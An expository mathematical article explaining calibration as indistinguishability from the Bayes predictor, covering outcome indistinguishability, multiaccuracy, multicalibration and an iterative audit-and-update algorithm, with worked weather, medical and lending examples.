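# Calibration as indistinguishability from the Bayes predictor

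## What are calibration and the Bayes predictor?

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. Meteorologists and statisticians have judged forecasts this way for decades. Computer scientists adopted the idea because machine-learning systems also output probabilities, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis or that a certain word comes next in a text. In the 2020s they added a second interpretation, which compares the real world with an imagined one where every stated probability is true. Under this interpretation, a forecaster is calibrated when nobody who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes can tell the two worlds apart.

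Calibration is needed because nobody observes a probability. A forecaster gives a 0.6 chance of rain, and then it rains or it doesn't. One day's outcome is not enough to distinguish a forecast of 0.6 from a forecast of 0.9. Höltgen explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) that the difference appears over many events: we expect about 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 to happen, and about 90 of 100 events forecast at 0.9. This more or less settles the matter for a coin, which anyone can throw again, but tomorrow's weather in Seoul happens only once. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) use that example in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* to argue that there is in general no way to verify the probability of a single case. No two days have exactly the same atmospheric readings, so the frequency we would quote for tomorrow depends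 on which past days we count as similar, which philosophers of science call the reference class problem.

### Predictors, the Bayes predictor and calibration

Let a case $x$ be everything the forecaster has on record about one day, such as pressure, temperature and season. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Nature is a probability distribution over pairs of case and outcome, and a draw from it is a random day together with its weather. A *predictor* is a function $p$ that gives each case a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, which one reads as the probability of rain. Write $y^*$ for the outcome that nature produces. The *Bayes predictor* is then the function

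$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x],$$

the average outcome over all days with record $x$. For a yes-or-no outcome this average is the same number as the conditional probability of a 1.

The Bayes predictor gives the true probabilities only relative to the information in $x$. If $x$ also included a humidity reading, days that used to share a record would split into damp and dry ones with different chances of rain. If $x$ fully determined the weather, $p^*$ would take only the values 0 and 1. The statistician Philip Dawid built a theory on this dependence in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), where the objectively correct forecasts for a sequence of outcomes vary with the information used to make them.

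An obvious goal for a forecaster would be to find $p^*$, or something close to it. But the values of $p^*$ never appear in any data set, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) stress in their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*; the data hold only outcomes, and if every record occurs once, each value of $p^*$ leaves behind a single 0 or 1. Calibration is a more modest standard, and one that refers only to things people can count. A predictor $p$ is *perfectly calibrated* if

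$$\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid p(x) = v] = v$$

for every value $v$ that $p$ takes. The average here runs over all days with forecast $v$, however different their records. An earlier paper, Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), counts it as an advantage of this criterion that nobody needs to worry about the "true" probability of rain on a given day, or to find a set of days that are alike in all relevant respects. Real forecasters can come close to the standard. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from forecasting programmes in the United States that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably, "reliability" being the meteorologists' word for calibration.

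The Bayes predictor is perfectly calibrated, since rain has probability $v$ on every day with $p^*(x) = v$. But a perfectly calibrated predictor can be far from the Bayes predictor. Suppose it rains on 40 percent of days and a forecaster says 0.4 every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because every day gets the same forecast and it rains on 40 percent of them. So a constant predictor equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives no information specific to any day. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, makes the same point for outcomes with any number of values.

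Many calibrated predictors lie between these two, and they can disagree about a single case. *Refinement as a Service* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely cases A, B and C, whose true probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. A predictor that assigns 0.2 to A and B and 0.8 to C is calibrated. A predictor that assigns 0.2 to A and 0.5 to both B and C is also calibrated, because 0.5 is the average of 0.2 and 0.8. They disagree about B because the first groups it with A and the second groups it with C. DeGroot and Fienberg ordered calibrated forecasters by what they called refinement. The constant forecaster is the least refined, and the most refined is one who predicts only 0 or 1 and is always right.

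### Acting on forecasts and scoring them

People want forecasts in order to do something with them. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1, that getting wet without one costs 0.9, and that nothing else costs anything. These are Gopalan and Hu's numbers. If the chance of rain is $v$, carrying the umbrella costs $0.1(1-v)$ on average and leaving it at home costs $0.9v$. Carrying is at least as good when

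$$0.1(1-v) \le 0.9v, \quad\text{that is, when } v \ge 0.1.$$

A *decision task* is a set of actions with a payoff for each pair of action and outcome (here the payoff is minus the cost). The *best response* to a forecast is the action that would be optimal if the forecast were the true probability. Another walker may have a different threshold for carrying an umbrella. The walker in Höltgen's version of the story loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet, and so carries it when the forecast exceeds 0.25. Both walkers can use the same forecast, which is a good reason to publish a probability instead of advice on whether to carry an umbrella.

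Best responding to a forecast means acting as if the forecast came from $p^*$, though it usually doesn't. If the predictor is calibrated, this is still the best rule among those that depend only on the forecast. The later discussion of what calibration guarantees decision makers covers this theorem.

Forecasts also need grading. A loss $\ell(v, y)$ is a penalty for stating $v$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$, and a loss is *proper* if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. Squared error, $(y - v)^2$, is proper. If rain has probability $q$, the expected penalty for saying $v$ is

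$$q(1-v)^2 + (1-q)v^2 = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $v = q$ and nowhere else. Absolute error, $|y - v|$, looks just as reasonable and is not proper: a forecaster who believes in a 30 percent chance of rain gets the lowest expected penalty by saying 0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, who work with rewards in place of losses, trace the term "proper" to a paper of 1968 and the idea at least to 1952. They call a rule strictly proper if the truth is the only optimum.

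*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) notes that any loss on actions becomes a proper loss on forecasts when the listener takes the action that minimizes expected loss under the forecast. In the umbrella case, a listener given a forecast of 0.1 or more carries the umbrella and incurs a loss of 0.1 if the day is dry. Given a lower forecast, the listener leaves it at home and incurs a loss of 0.9 if it rains. The resulting loss on forecasts is proper because a forecaster who knows the true probability cannot reduce the listener's expected loss by stating another number. It is not strictly proper, since all forecasts on the same side of 0.1 lead to the same action.

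One could try to find $p^*$ without calibration, by minimizing a proper loss. Squared error has been the standard candidate since Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The best constant forecast, 0.3 every time, would have scored 0.42. So squared error separates a skilled forecaster from the constant one, which calibration cannot do.

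It does not, however, show how far a predictor is from $p^*$. Write the error $y^* - p(x)$ as $(y^* - p^*(x)) + (p^*(x) - p(x))$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $y^* - p^*(x)$ averages to zero for every fixed $x$, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y^* - p(x))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(y^* - p^*(x))^2].$$

The first term on the right is the distance from $p$ to the Bayes predictor $p^*$. The second is noise, which adds the same amount to every predictor's expected loss, including that of $p^*$. So if two predictors are tested on the same days, the one with the lower expected loss is closer to $p^*$. The total is also an upper bound on the distance. But the data give only the total, not how much of it is distance and how much is noise.

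A predictor that outputs 1/2 for every case has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. If rain each day is a fair coin flip, the predictor equals $p^*$ and all of the error is noise. If half the days have a record that guarantees rain and the other half have a record that rules it out, there is no noise, and all of the error comes from the predictor's distance from $p^*$.

A low loss can be just as uninformative when the event is rare. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, the constant forecast 0.01 has a squared error of only 0.0099. The chance of rain may really be 0.01 every day, or some reading in $x$ may predict every shower, in which case the forecast is off by 0.99 on every rainy day. Gneiting and Raftery give a related warning against comparing scores across places or seasons, because some weather is easier to predict.

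### Real and simulated outcomes

We can't observe $p^*$, but we can ask what the world would look like if $p$ were the Bayes predictor. We draw a case $x$ from nature as before. The *real outcome* $y^*$ is what nature produces for $x$. To get the *simulated outcome* $y^p$, we ignore $y^*$ and flip a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p(x)$. The simulated world has the same cases as the real one, and every forecast in it is correct by construction. Collina and colleagues call this world "Optimistica". Anyone who has the predictor and a supply of cases can generate it.

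Gopalan and Hu take this comparison from the outcome indistinguishability framework that Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona published in 2021. That work dealt with stronger notions than plain calibration. Gopalan and Hu think it plausible that somebody saw calibration this way earlier, though they found no reference. The central fact is a short lemma:

> A predictor $p$ is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs $(p(x), y^*)$ and $(p(x), y^p)$ have the same distribution.

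To prove this, note that the cases are the same in both worlds, so each forecast value appears equally often in both, and the worlds can differ only in the outcomes that accompany a given forecast. Among cases with $p(x) = v$, the outcome is 1 with probability $v$ in the simulated world and with probability $\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid p(x) = v]$ in the real world. The probability of a 1 determines the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome, so the two worlds agree on these cases exactly when $\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid p(x) = v] = v$. Perfect calibration is defined as this equation holding for every $v$.

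To illustrate the lemma, suppose the whole population is 100 days. The forecaster gives a 0.2 chance of rain on 60 days and 0.7 on the other 40. It rains on 12 of the first group and 28 of the second. The simulated column shows averages over the coin flips, since a single run would vary around them.

| Forecast | Weather | Real days | Simulated days, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | rain | 12 | 60 × 0.2 = 12 |
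| 0.2 | dry | 48 | 60 × 0.8 = 48 |
| 0.7 | rain | 28 | 40 × 0.7 = 28 |
| 0.7 | dry | 12 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 |

The columns match, so the predictor is calibrated. If the forecaster had said 0.9 instead of 0.7, the real world would still have 28 rainy days in that group, but the simulated one would have 36. Counting the rainy days in the 0.9 group would then distinguish the two worlds. How to turn such gaps into a measure of approximate calibration is a separate question, and harder than it looks.

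It rains on 40 of the 100 days, so a constant forecast of 0.4 also gives two matching columns, with 40 rainy days and 60 dry ones in each. The lemma does not distinguish the two forecasters, but one may be more useful than the other to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Höltgen's walker with the threshold at 0.25 carries the umbrella every day under the constant forecast, with a loss of 1 on each of the 60 dry days, for a total of 60. Under the two-valued forecast, the same walker leaves it at home on the 60 low-forecast days, gets wet on 12 of them at a loss of 3 each, and carries it needlessly on 12 other days at a loss of 1 each, for a total of 48. The walker with the threshold at 0.1 carries the umbrella every day under either forecast, because all the forecast values are above 0.1.

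The lemma also does not imply that $p$ is close to $p^*$. Suppose the record $x$ includes a barometer reading, and that among the 40 days with forecast 0.7, the pressure was low on the 28 rainy days and high on the 12 dry days. Then $p^*$ is 1 on the low-pressure days and 0 on the others. The forecast differs from $p^*$ by 0.3 on 28 days and by 0.7 on 12, but the table does not change. An observer who sees the barometer reading could immediately tell the simulation from the real world. In the real world it rains on all 28 low-pressure days and none of the other 12, while in the simulated world it rains on about 20 of the 28 and about 8 of the 12. Calibration guarantees a match only for observers who see only the forecast and the outcome, whereas the general form of outcome indistinguishability also allows tests that see the case.

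## What is outcome indistinguishability?

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) is a definition that specifies in advance which observers, such as those with a barometer or those without one, must be unable to tell the simulated world from the real one. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020; presented at a conference in 2021) introduced it for predictions about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. As with tomorrow's weather, this probability cannot be determined from a frequency, because a modern medical record, which can include the genome, matches only one patient.

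### The definition

A *test* is a procedure that receives a case together with an outcome, and perhaps some information about the predictor, and outputs 0 or 1. Cryptographers say "distinguisher", and so do Dwork and colleagues. Fix a class $\mathcal{A}$ of tests and a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$. A predictor $p$ satisfies $(\mathcal{A}, \varepsilon)$-outcome indistinguishability if every test $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$ has

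$$\Big|\Pr[A(x, y^*; p) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, y^p; p) = 1]\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The first probability refers to real outcomes and the second to simulated ones. The $p$ after the semicolon is the information the test is given about the predictor, which can be nothing or the whole program. The left-hand side is the *distinguishing advantage* of $A$, and a predictor *passes* the class when no test in the class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) lets a test output any score between 0 and 1 and compares the average scores.

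In the example with 100 days, 40 had a forecast of 0.7. Among those 40, it rained on the 28 days with low pressure and on no others. A test that outputs 1 when the forecast is 0.7, the pressure is low and it rains does so on 28 percent of real days and 28 × 0.7 = 19.6 percent of simulated days, an advantage of 0.084. A sharper test also outputs 1 when the forecast is 0.7, the pressure is high and it stays dry. It outputs 1 on 40 percent of real days and 23.2 percent of simulated days, an advantage of 0.168.

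A short calculation shows where an advantage comes from. Fix a case $x$ and suppose its outcome is 1 with probability $q$. Then the test outputs 1 with probability $A(x,0) + q\,(A(x,1) - A(x,0))$, leaving out the $p$ after the semicolon. Nature has $q = p^*(x)$ and the simulation has $q = p(x)$. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over cases gives

$$\text{advantage of } A = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(x) - p(x))\,(A(x,1) - A(x,0))\big]\Big|.$$

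A test can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes sampled from the predictor only if the test's output depends on the outcome in some cases and the predictor's errors on those cases don't cancel.

If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every possible test, it contains one for which $A(x,1) - A(x,0)$ is $+1$ wherever $p$ is too low and $-1$ wherever $p$ is too high. The advantage of that test is $\mathbb{E}|p^*(x) - p(x)|$, the average distance from the Bayes predictor. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) points out that no test can do better. The sharper barometer test attains this maximum if the forecast of 0.2 was exactly right on the other 60 days. Passing every test therefore means nearly finding $p^*$, so the definition is useful only when $\mathcal{A}$ is smaller.

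The choice of class also determines which errors matter. Hu and colleagues give the example of a car that has to detect obstructions on the road, where missing a parked vehicle is far worse than missing some leaves. They would sometimes prefer a predictor whose average distance from the truth is 0.2, but against which no test for large obstructions has an advantage above 0.01, to a predictor with about 0.1 on both measures.

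OI requires a test to output 1 equally often on real and simulated outcomes, so too many 1s in the simulation are as bad as too few. Neither output counts as a pass, unlike in the older forecasting literature, where forecasters want to pass a test and true probabilities pass it with high probability. Dwork and colleagues describe a test that estimates the outcome rates in two groups of people and outputs 0 with probability equal to the gap. If the real rates differ a lot, the test will usually output 0 on real data, and it should do so on simulated data too. If the real rates are the same, the test can reveal a predictor that gives the groups different rates.

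### The origin in cryptography

The idea of restricting the observer comes from cryptography. Two probability distributions are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm that receives a sample from one of them can guess which one it came from appreciably better than chance. "Efficient" usually means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) describes computational indistinguishability as pivotal in modern cryptography and as weaker than statistical closeness, which requires every event to have nearly the same probability in both distributions.

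A pseudorandom generator shows how large the difference can be. It is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Stretching 100 bits to 200 produces at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. An observer with unlimited time could list all the generator's outputs, and a truly random string would almost never be on the list. An efficient observer can't go through such a list and, if the generator is good, has no other reliable way to tell its output from a random string. The output can then replace coin flips in any efficient program. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

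Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, uses a thought experiment to illustrate that randomness is relative to the observer's information and computing power. Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob guesses before the flip, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion in principle determines the result, but he is presumably still right half the time because he can't measure the motion accurately. Precise instruments don't help if he can't process their readings before the coin lands. He might do substantially better if he also has a computer powerful enough to solve the equations of motion in time.

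In pseudorandomness, a simple deterministic procedure imitates a random string. OI reverses this, using a simple random model to imitate nature, which may follow complicated deterministic laws. The model flips a coin for each case.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a world in which the outcome is fixed at 1 for half of all cases and at 0 for the other half, so the Bayes predictor takes only the values 0 and 1. If the halves are easy to tell apart, a predictor can come close to the Bayes predictor. But if no efficient observer can correctly guess which half a random case belongs to with probability much above 1/2, the constant prediction 1/2 passes every efficient test, although it is off by 1/2 on every case.

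To see why, suppose some efficient test $A$ did have an advantage against this prediction. We can use $A$ to guess the hidden half. Given a case $x$, flip a fair coin to get a made-up outcome $b$ and run $A(x, b)$. If the output is 1, guess $b$; if it is 0, guess the opposite. Write $f(x)$ for the true outcome. The guess is right if the coin happened to give $f(x)$ and the test output 1, or if the coin gave the other value and the test output 0. The probability of being right is therefore, on average over cases,

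$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(x, f(x)) - A(x, 1 - f(x))\big].$$

The second term equals $\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - \tfrac12)(A(x,1) - A(x,0))]$, whose absolute value is the advantage of $A$. A test with advantage 0.1 would thus give an efficient way to guess the half correctly 60 percent of the time (reversing every guess if the expectation is negative), which we assumed is impossible.

As the desert and coin-flip examples showed, squared error cannot distinguish a world of chance from one where the record determines every outcome. OI can distinguish them if the class contains a test that can sort the cases into their two halves. The test outputs 1 when the outcome matches the case's half, which always happens in the real world but only half the time in the simulated one.

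### Four levels of access

How much a test can find out also depends on what it may learn about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival under a certain treatment. The board receives files of past patients. The outcome in a file is either what happened to the patient or a coin flip with the program's probability, and the board tries to tell which. There are four levels of access:

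1. With *no access* to the program, the board has only the patient's record and the outcome.
2. With *sample access*, each file also contains the program's prediction for that patient.
3. With *oracle access*, the board may also run the program on any other patient, for instance to see how it treats people similar to the one in the file.
4. With *code access*, the board has the program's full code.

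Each level includes the ones before it. A board with sample access can ignore the predictions, and a board with oracle access can get the prediction in question with a single query. A board with the code can answer its own queries by running it, provided we allow longer computations for longer programs.

With sample access, the board can already catch failures it would miss without seeing the predictions. Suppose that every patient's true chance of survival is 1/2, but the program predicts 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, using a rule too complicated for the board to reproduce. Without the predictions, the board can't tell real files from simulated ones, because in files of either kind about half of the patients survive in every group it can pick out. With the predictions, it can check whether the outcome equals the prediction, which is always true in simulated files but true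 only half the time in real ones.

Queries help the board further only if it can choose them after opening the file. Suppose the board must make all its queries beforehand and can keep only a short summary of the answers, say $t$ bits. For each of the $2^t$ possible summaries, Dwork and colleagues take one sample-access test with that summary built in. A predictor that passes all of these tests also passes the original one. If the queries can depend on the file, the board can do much more, and a predictor may have to be far more complex than the tests to pass them.

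A real board would look at many files together. The definition covers this too, but the tolerance for tests on one file must be smaller. Suppose a test on $m$ files has an advantage of $\varepsilon$. If we replace the $m$ real outcomes with simulated ones one at a time, the test's probability of outputting 1 changes by $\varepsilon$ in total, so by $\varepsilon/m$ per step on average. A test on one file can use this by placing the file in a random position, filling the positions on one side with real outcomes and those on the other side with simulated ones, and running the large test. Its advantage is at least $\varepsilon/m$. Dwork and colleagues prove this for boards with oracle access and a stock of real files, which they need to fill the other positions. Limiting tests on one file to an advantage of 0.001 is therefore enough to limit tests on 100 files to 0.1.

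### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

An equivalent description of the first two levels, in terms of groups of people, comes from earlier work on fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider a lender who wants to predict who will repay a mortgage. Members of a community $S$ are on average poor and unlikely to repay. An algorithm that maximizes the lender's returns might concentrate on customers outside $S$ and give everyone in $S$ the same low probability. If that probability is the average repayment rate in $S$, the predictions are perfectly calibrated within $S$, but members who could repay lose their chance of a loan.

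Their remedy is to make demands for every group in a large collection $\mathcal{C}$. The groups may overlap, and they may be parts of other groups, such as the creditworthy members of $S$. A predictor is *multiaccurate* on $\mathcal{C}$, up to an error $\alpha$, if every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ satisfies

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid x \in S]\,\Big| \le \alpha.$$

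The average prediction in the group has to match the average outcome. The program with the scrambled predictions of 0 and 1 meets this condition for simple groups, which shows how weak it is. A predictor is *multicalibrated* on $\mathcal{C}$ if it is calibrated within every group, so that for every $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every value $v$ that it predicts there,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v] - v\,\Big| \le \alpha.$$

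The formal definition makes an exception for values that are rare within the group, because a modest sample has too few such cases to check. The exceptions cover at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the group. For all other values, the average within the slice may be off by at most $\alpha$, however small the slice. If the allowance instead depended on the slice's share of the whole population, a predictor could easily exploit it by giving people one of $1/\alpha$ values at random, which would make every slice too small to violate the condition.

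No predictor can be accurate for every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.8 on each of ten days in city A and 0.2 on each of ten days in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A could complain that the forecaster gave a much higher probability of rain for A's sunny days than for B's, but nobody could have identified the sunny days in advance. The collection $\mathcal{C}$ should therefore contain groups that a reasonably simple computation can identify from the record, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

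A predictor can be calibrated without being multicalibrated. Gopalan and Hu mention a disease predictor that is calibrated over all patients but not over those with a certain medical history. The following numerical example has 1,000 patients and a program that predicts survival. $G$ is the group with the medical history.

| Predicted chance of survival | Patients in $G$ | Other patients | All patients |
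|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100, of whom 40 survive | 400, of whom 60 survive | 500, of whom 100 survive |
| 0.6 | 100, of whom 40 survive | 400, of whom 260 survive | 500, of whom 300 survive |

The program is perfectly calibrated overall because, as the last column shows, 20 percent of the patients with prediction 0.2 survive and 60 percent of those with prediction 0.6 do. But in $G$, 40 percent survive whichever prediction they get, so a doctor who gives up on the patients in $G$ with prediction 0.2 is making a mistake. The errors in $G$ don't appear in the overall rates because the other patients are more numerous and have smaller errors in the opposite direction, which cancel them out (15 percent survive instead of 20, and 65 percent instead of 60).

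The program is also multiaccurate with zero error for $G$ and for the other patients, because the average prediction is 0.4 in each group and 40 percent of each group survives. Only a check that uses both the group and the prediction can detect the fault.

### From groups to tests and back

Dwork and colleagues prove that passing tests without access to the predictor amounts to multiaccuracy, and passing tests with sample access amounts to multicalibration. To turn a group $S$ into a test, let $A_S(x, y)$ output 1 when $x$ is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. On real outcomes this happens with probability $\Pr[x \in S] \cdot \mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x \in S]$, and on simulated outcomes with probability $\Pr[x \in S] \cdot \mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid x \in S]$. The advantage is the absolute difference:

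$$\text{advantage of } A_S = \Pr[x \in S] \cdot \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid x \in S]\,\Big|.$$

The second factor is the error that multiaccuracy limits. Suppose every group in $\mathcal{C}$ makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population. If no test $A_S$ has an advantage above $\alpha\gamma$, dividing by $\Pr[x \in S]$ shows that the error in every group is at most $\alpha$.

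Because of the factor $\gamma$, a predictor can pass the test despite a large error on a small group. Hu and colleagues describe a minority that makes up 10 percent of borrowers and repays 40 percent of the time, and a classifier that assumes nobody in the minority will repay. If we read this as a prediction of 0, the error within the group is 0.4 but the advantage of the test is only 0.04, so the classifier would pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

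In the other direction, take a test $A$ without access to the predictor and without randomness of its own. It yields two groups, one for each outcome:

$$S_1 = \{x : A(x, 1) = 1\}, \qquad S_0 = \{x : A(x, 0) = 1\}.$$

The test outputs 1 exactly when $x$ is in $S_1$ and the outcome is 1, or $x$ is in $S_0$ and the outcome is 0. These two events cannot happen together, so their probabilities add up. For $S_1$, the real and simulated probabilities differ by $\Pr[x \in S_1]$ times the gap between the average outcome and the average prediction in $S_1$. The same holds for $S_0$ with the sign reversed, since a group with too many 1s has too few 0s. By the triangle inequality,

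$$\text{advantage of } A \le \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \Pr[x \in S_b] \cdot \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x \in S_b] - \mathbb{E}[p(x) \mid x \in S_b]\,\Big|.$$

If the predictor is multiaccurate on all such groups with error $\varepsilon/2$, the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$. For the sharper barometer test, $S_1$ consists of the 28 low-pressure days and $S_0$ of the 12 high-pressure days. The sum is 0.28 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.168, the advantage we found by counting.

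Translating between tests and groups adds little computation, because deciding whether someone belongs to $S_b$ takes one run of the test, and running $A_S$ takes one membership check. So a class of efficient tests corresponds to a collection of efficiently identifiable groups.

For multicalibration, we cut each group into slices $\{x \in S : p(x) = v\}$ of people who get the same prediction. Calibration within $S$ means that the average outcome in each slice matches the average prediction, which is simply $v$. Multicalibration is therefore multiaccuracy on the slices. But the slices depend on the predictor, so a test can recognize them only if it receives the prediction, which is why multicalibration belongs to the second level. The test for a slice outputs 1 when $x$ is in $S$, the prediction is $v$ and the outcome is 1, and the same calculation as before gives

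$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[x \in S,\ p(x) = v] \cdot \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v] - v\,\Big|.$$

In the table, the slice of $G$ with prediction 0.2 holds a tenth of all patients and has an error of 0.2, so its test has an advantage of 0.02. Counting gives the same result, since out of 1,000 patients, 40 in the slice survive in the real world and 20 on average in the simulated one. The test for the whole of $G$ has no advantage, because the number of survivors in $G$ is 80 in both worlds.

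Slices can be very small, so the tolerance has to be much stricter than for multiaccuracy. Dwork and colleagues round predictions to a grid of about $m$ values. A slice that the definition doesn't exempt then contains at least a fraction $\alpha/m$ of its group, and so at least $\alpha\gamma/m$ of the population. To guarantee an error of at most $\alpha$ on such a slice, they require every advantage to be at most $\alpha^2\gamma/m$. With $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$ and $m = 10$, this limit is 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for multiaccuracy.

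In the reverse direction, each test with sample access yields a group $\{x : A(x, b, v) = 1\}$ for every outcome $b$ and every prediction $v$ on the grid. Multicalibration with error $\alpha$ on these groups limits the test's advantage to at most $4\alpha$. Half of this bound comes from the slices multicalibration covers and half from the rare values it exempts.

### The place of ordinary calibration

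Ordinary calibration is multicalibration with a single group, the whole population. It belongs to the second level, but its tests may use only the prediction and the outcome. If a predictor passes all such tests with zero advantage, the pairs $(p(x), y^*)$ and $(p(x), y^p)$ have the same distribution, which is how the lemma characterizes perfect calibration. For multicalibration, Gopalan and Hu add to each pair whether $x$ belongs to a given group in $\mathcal{C}$ and require the resulting triples to be indistinguishable.

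Calibration and multiaccuracy do not imply each other. A constant forecast at the base rate is calibrated, but it fails the multiaccuracy test for any sizeable group with a different rate. The scrambled predictions of 0 and 1 are multiaccurate on simple groups but badly calibrated. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues study the combination of the two conditions, which they call *calibrated multiaccuracy*. This combination is still weaker than multicalibration. For example, the survival program is calibrated overall and accurate on average in $G$, but patients in $G$ learn nothing about their individual chances from its predictions.

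## How is a predictor that passes the tests built?

We can build such a predictor without knowing the hidden values of $p^*$ by starting with a poor predictor and repairing it. A test that distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones also shows which predictions to raise and which to lower. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues built multicalibrated predictors by repeating such repairs, and Dwork and colleagues extended the method to tests with any level of access to the predictor.

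### Audit and update

Fix a class of tests and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a test $A$, let $\delta_A(x) = A(x,1) - A(x,0)$, which is $1$ if the test outputs 1 only for the outcome 1, $-1$ if it outputs 1 only for the outcome 0, and $0$ if the outcome makes no difference. Let $\Delta_A$ be the signed advantage of $A$, which is the probability that it outputs 1 on real outcomes minus the probability that it outputs 1 on simulated ones. The procedure is as follows.

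1. Start with any predictor $p$, for instance the constant 1/2.
2. Estimate $\Delta_A$ for the tests in the class. If none has $|\Delta_A| > \varepsilon$, stop.
3. Otherwise take a test with $|\Delta_A| > \varepsilon$. If $\Delta_A$ is positive, replace $p(x)$ by $p(x) + \varepsilon\,\delta_A(x)$ for every $x$. If it is negative, use $p(x) - \varepsilon\,\delta_A(x)$.
4. Set predictions below 0 to 0 and predictions above 1 to 1, and go back to step 2.

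None of these steps needs $p^*$; past outcomes and coin flips are enough.

In the example of the 100 days with the barometer, suppose the 40 days with forecast 0.7 make up the wet season, so that a test can recognize them by their date, and that the forecast of 0.2 is exactly right on the other 60 days. The class contains only the sharper barometer test, which outputs 1 when a day in the wet season is rainy with low pressure or dry with high pressure. In the real world, the test outputs 1 on all 40 wet-season days. We start from the forecaster's predictions and set $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

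| | Forecast, 28 low-pressure days | Forecast, 12 high-pressure days | Advantage of the test | Mean squared distance to $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.0840 |
| After round 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.128 | 0.0544 |
| After round 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.0328 |

The advantage is now below 0.1, so the procedure stops. The predictions are much closer to the truth, but they are no longer calibrated, since it rains on every day with forecast 0.9 and on no day with forecast 0.5. The procedure only enforces the tests in the class, and this class had no test for calibration. Adding such tests would not have helped at this tolerance. The days with forecast 0.5 have an error of 0.5 but make up only 12 percent of all days, so their test has an advantage of 0.06.

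### Why the procedure stops

The proof follows one quantity, the mean squared distance to the Bayes predictor, $\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x) - p(x))^2]$. Suppose $\Delta_A$ is positive (the other case is the same with signs reversed). Before clipping, the update changes the squared distance at $x$ from $(p^* - p)^2$ to $(p^* - p - \varepsilon\delta_A)^2$, which is a decrease of

$$2\varepsilon\,(p^*(x) - p(x))\,\delta_A(x) - \varepsilon^2\,\delta_A(x)^2.$$

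When we average over cases, the first term becomes $2\varepsilon\Delta_A$, because $\mathbb{E}[(p^* - p)\,\delta_A] = \Delta_A$ by the formula for the advantage in the previous section. This is more than $2\varepsilon^2$, and the second term is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the distance falls by more than $\varepsilon^2$ in every round. Clipping can only reduce the distance further, because $p^*(x)$ lies between 0 and 1.

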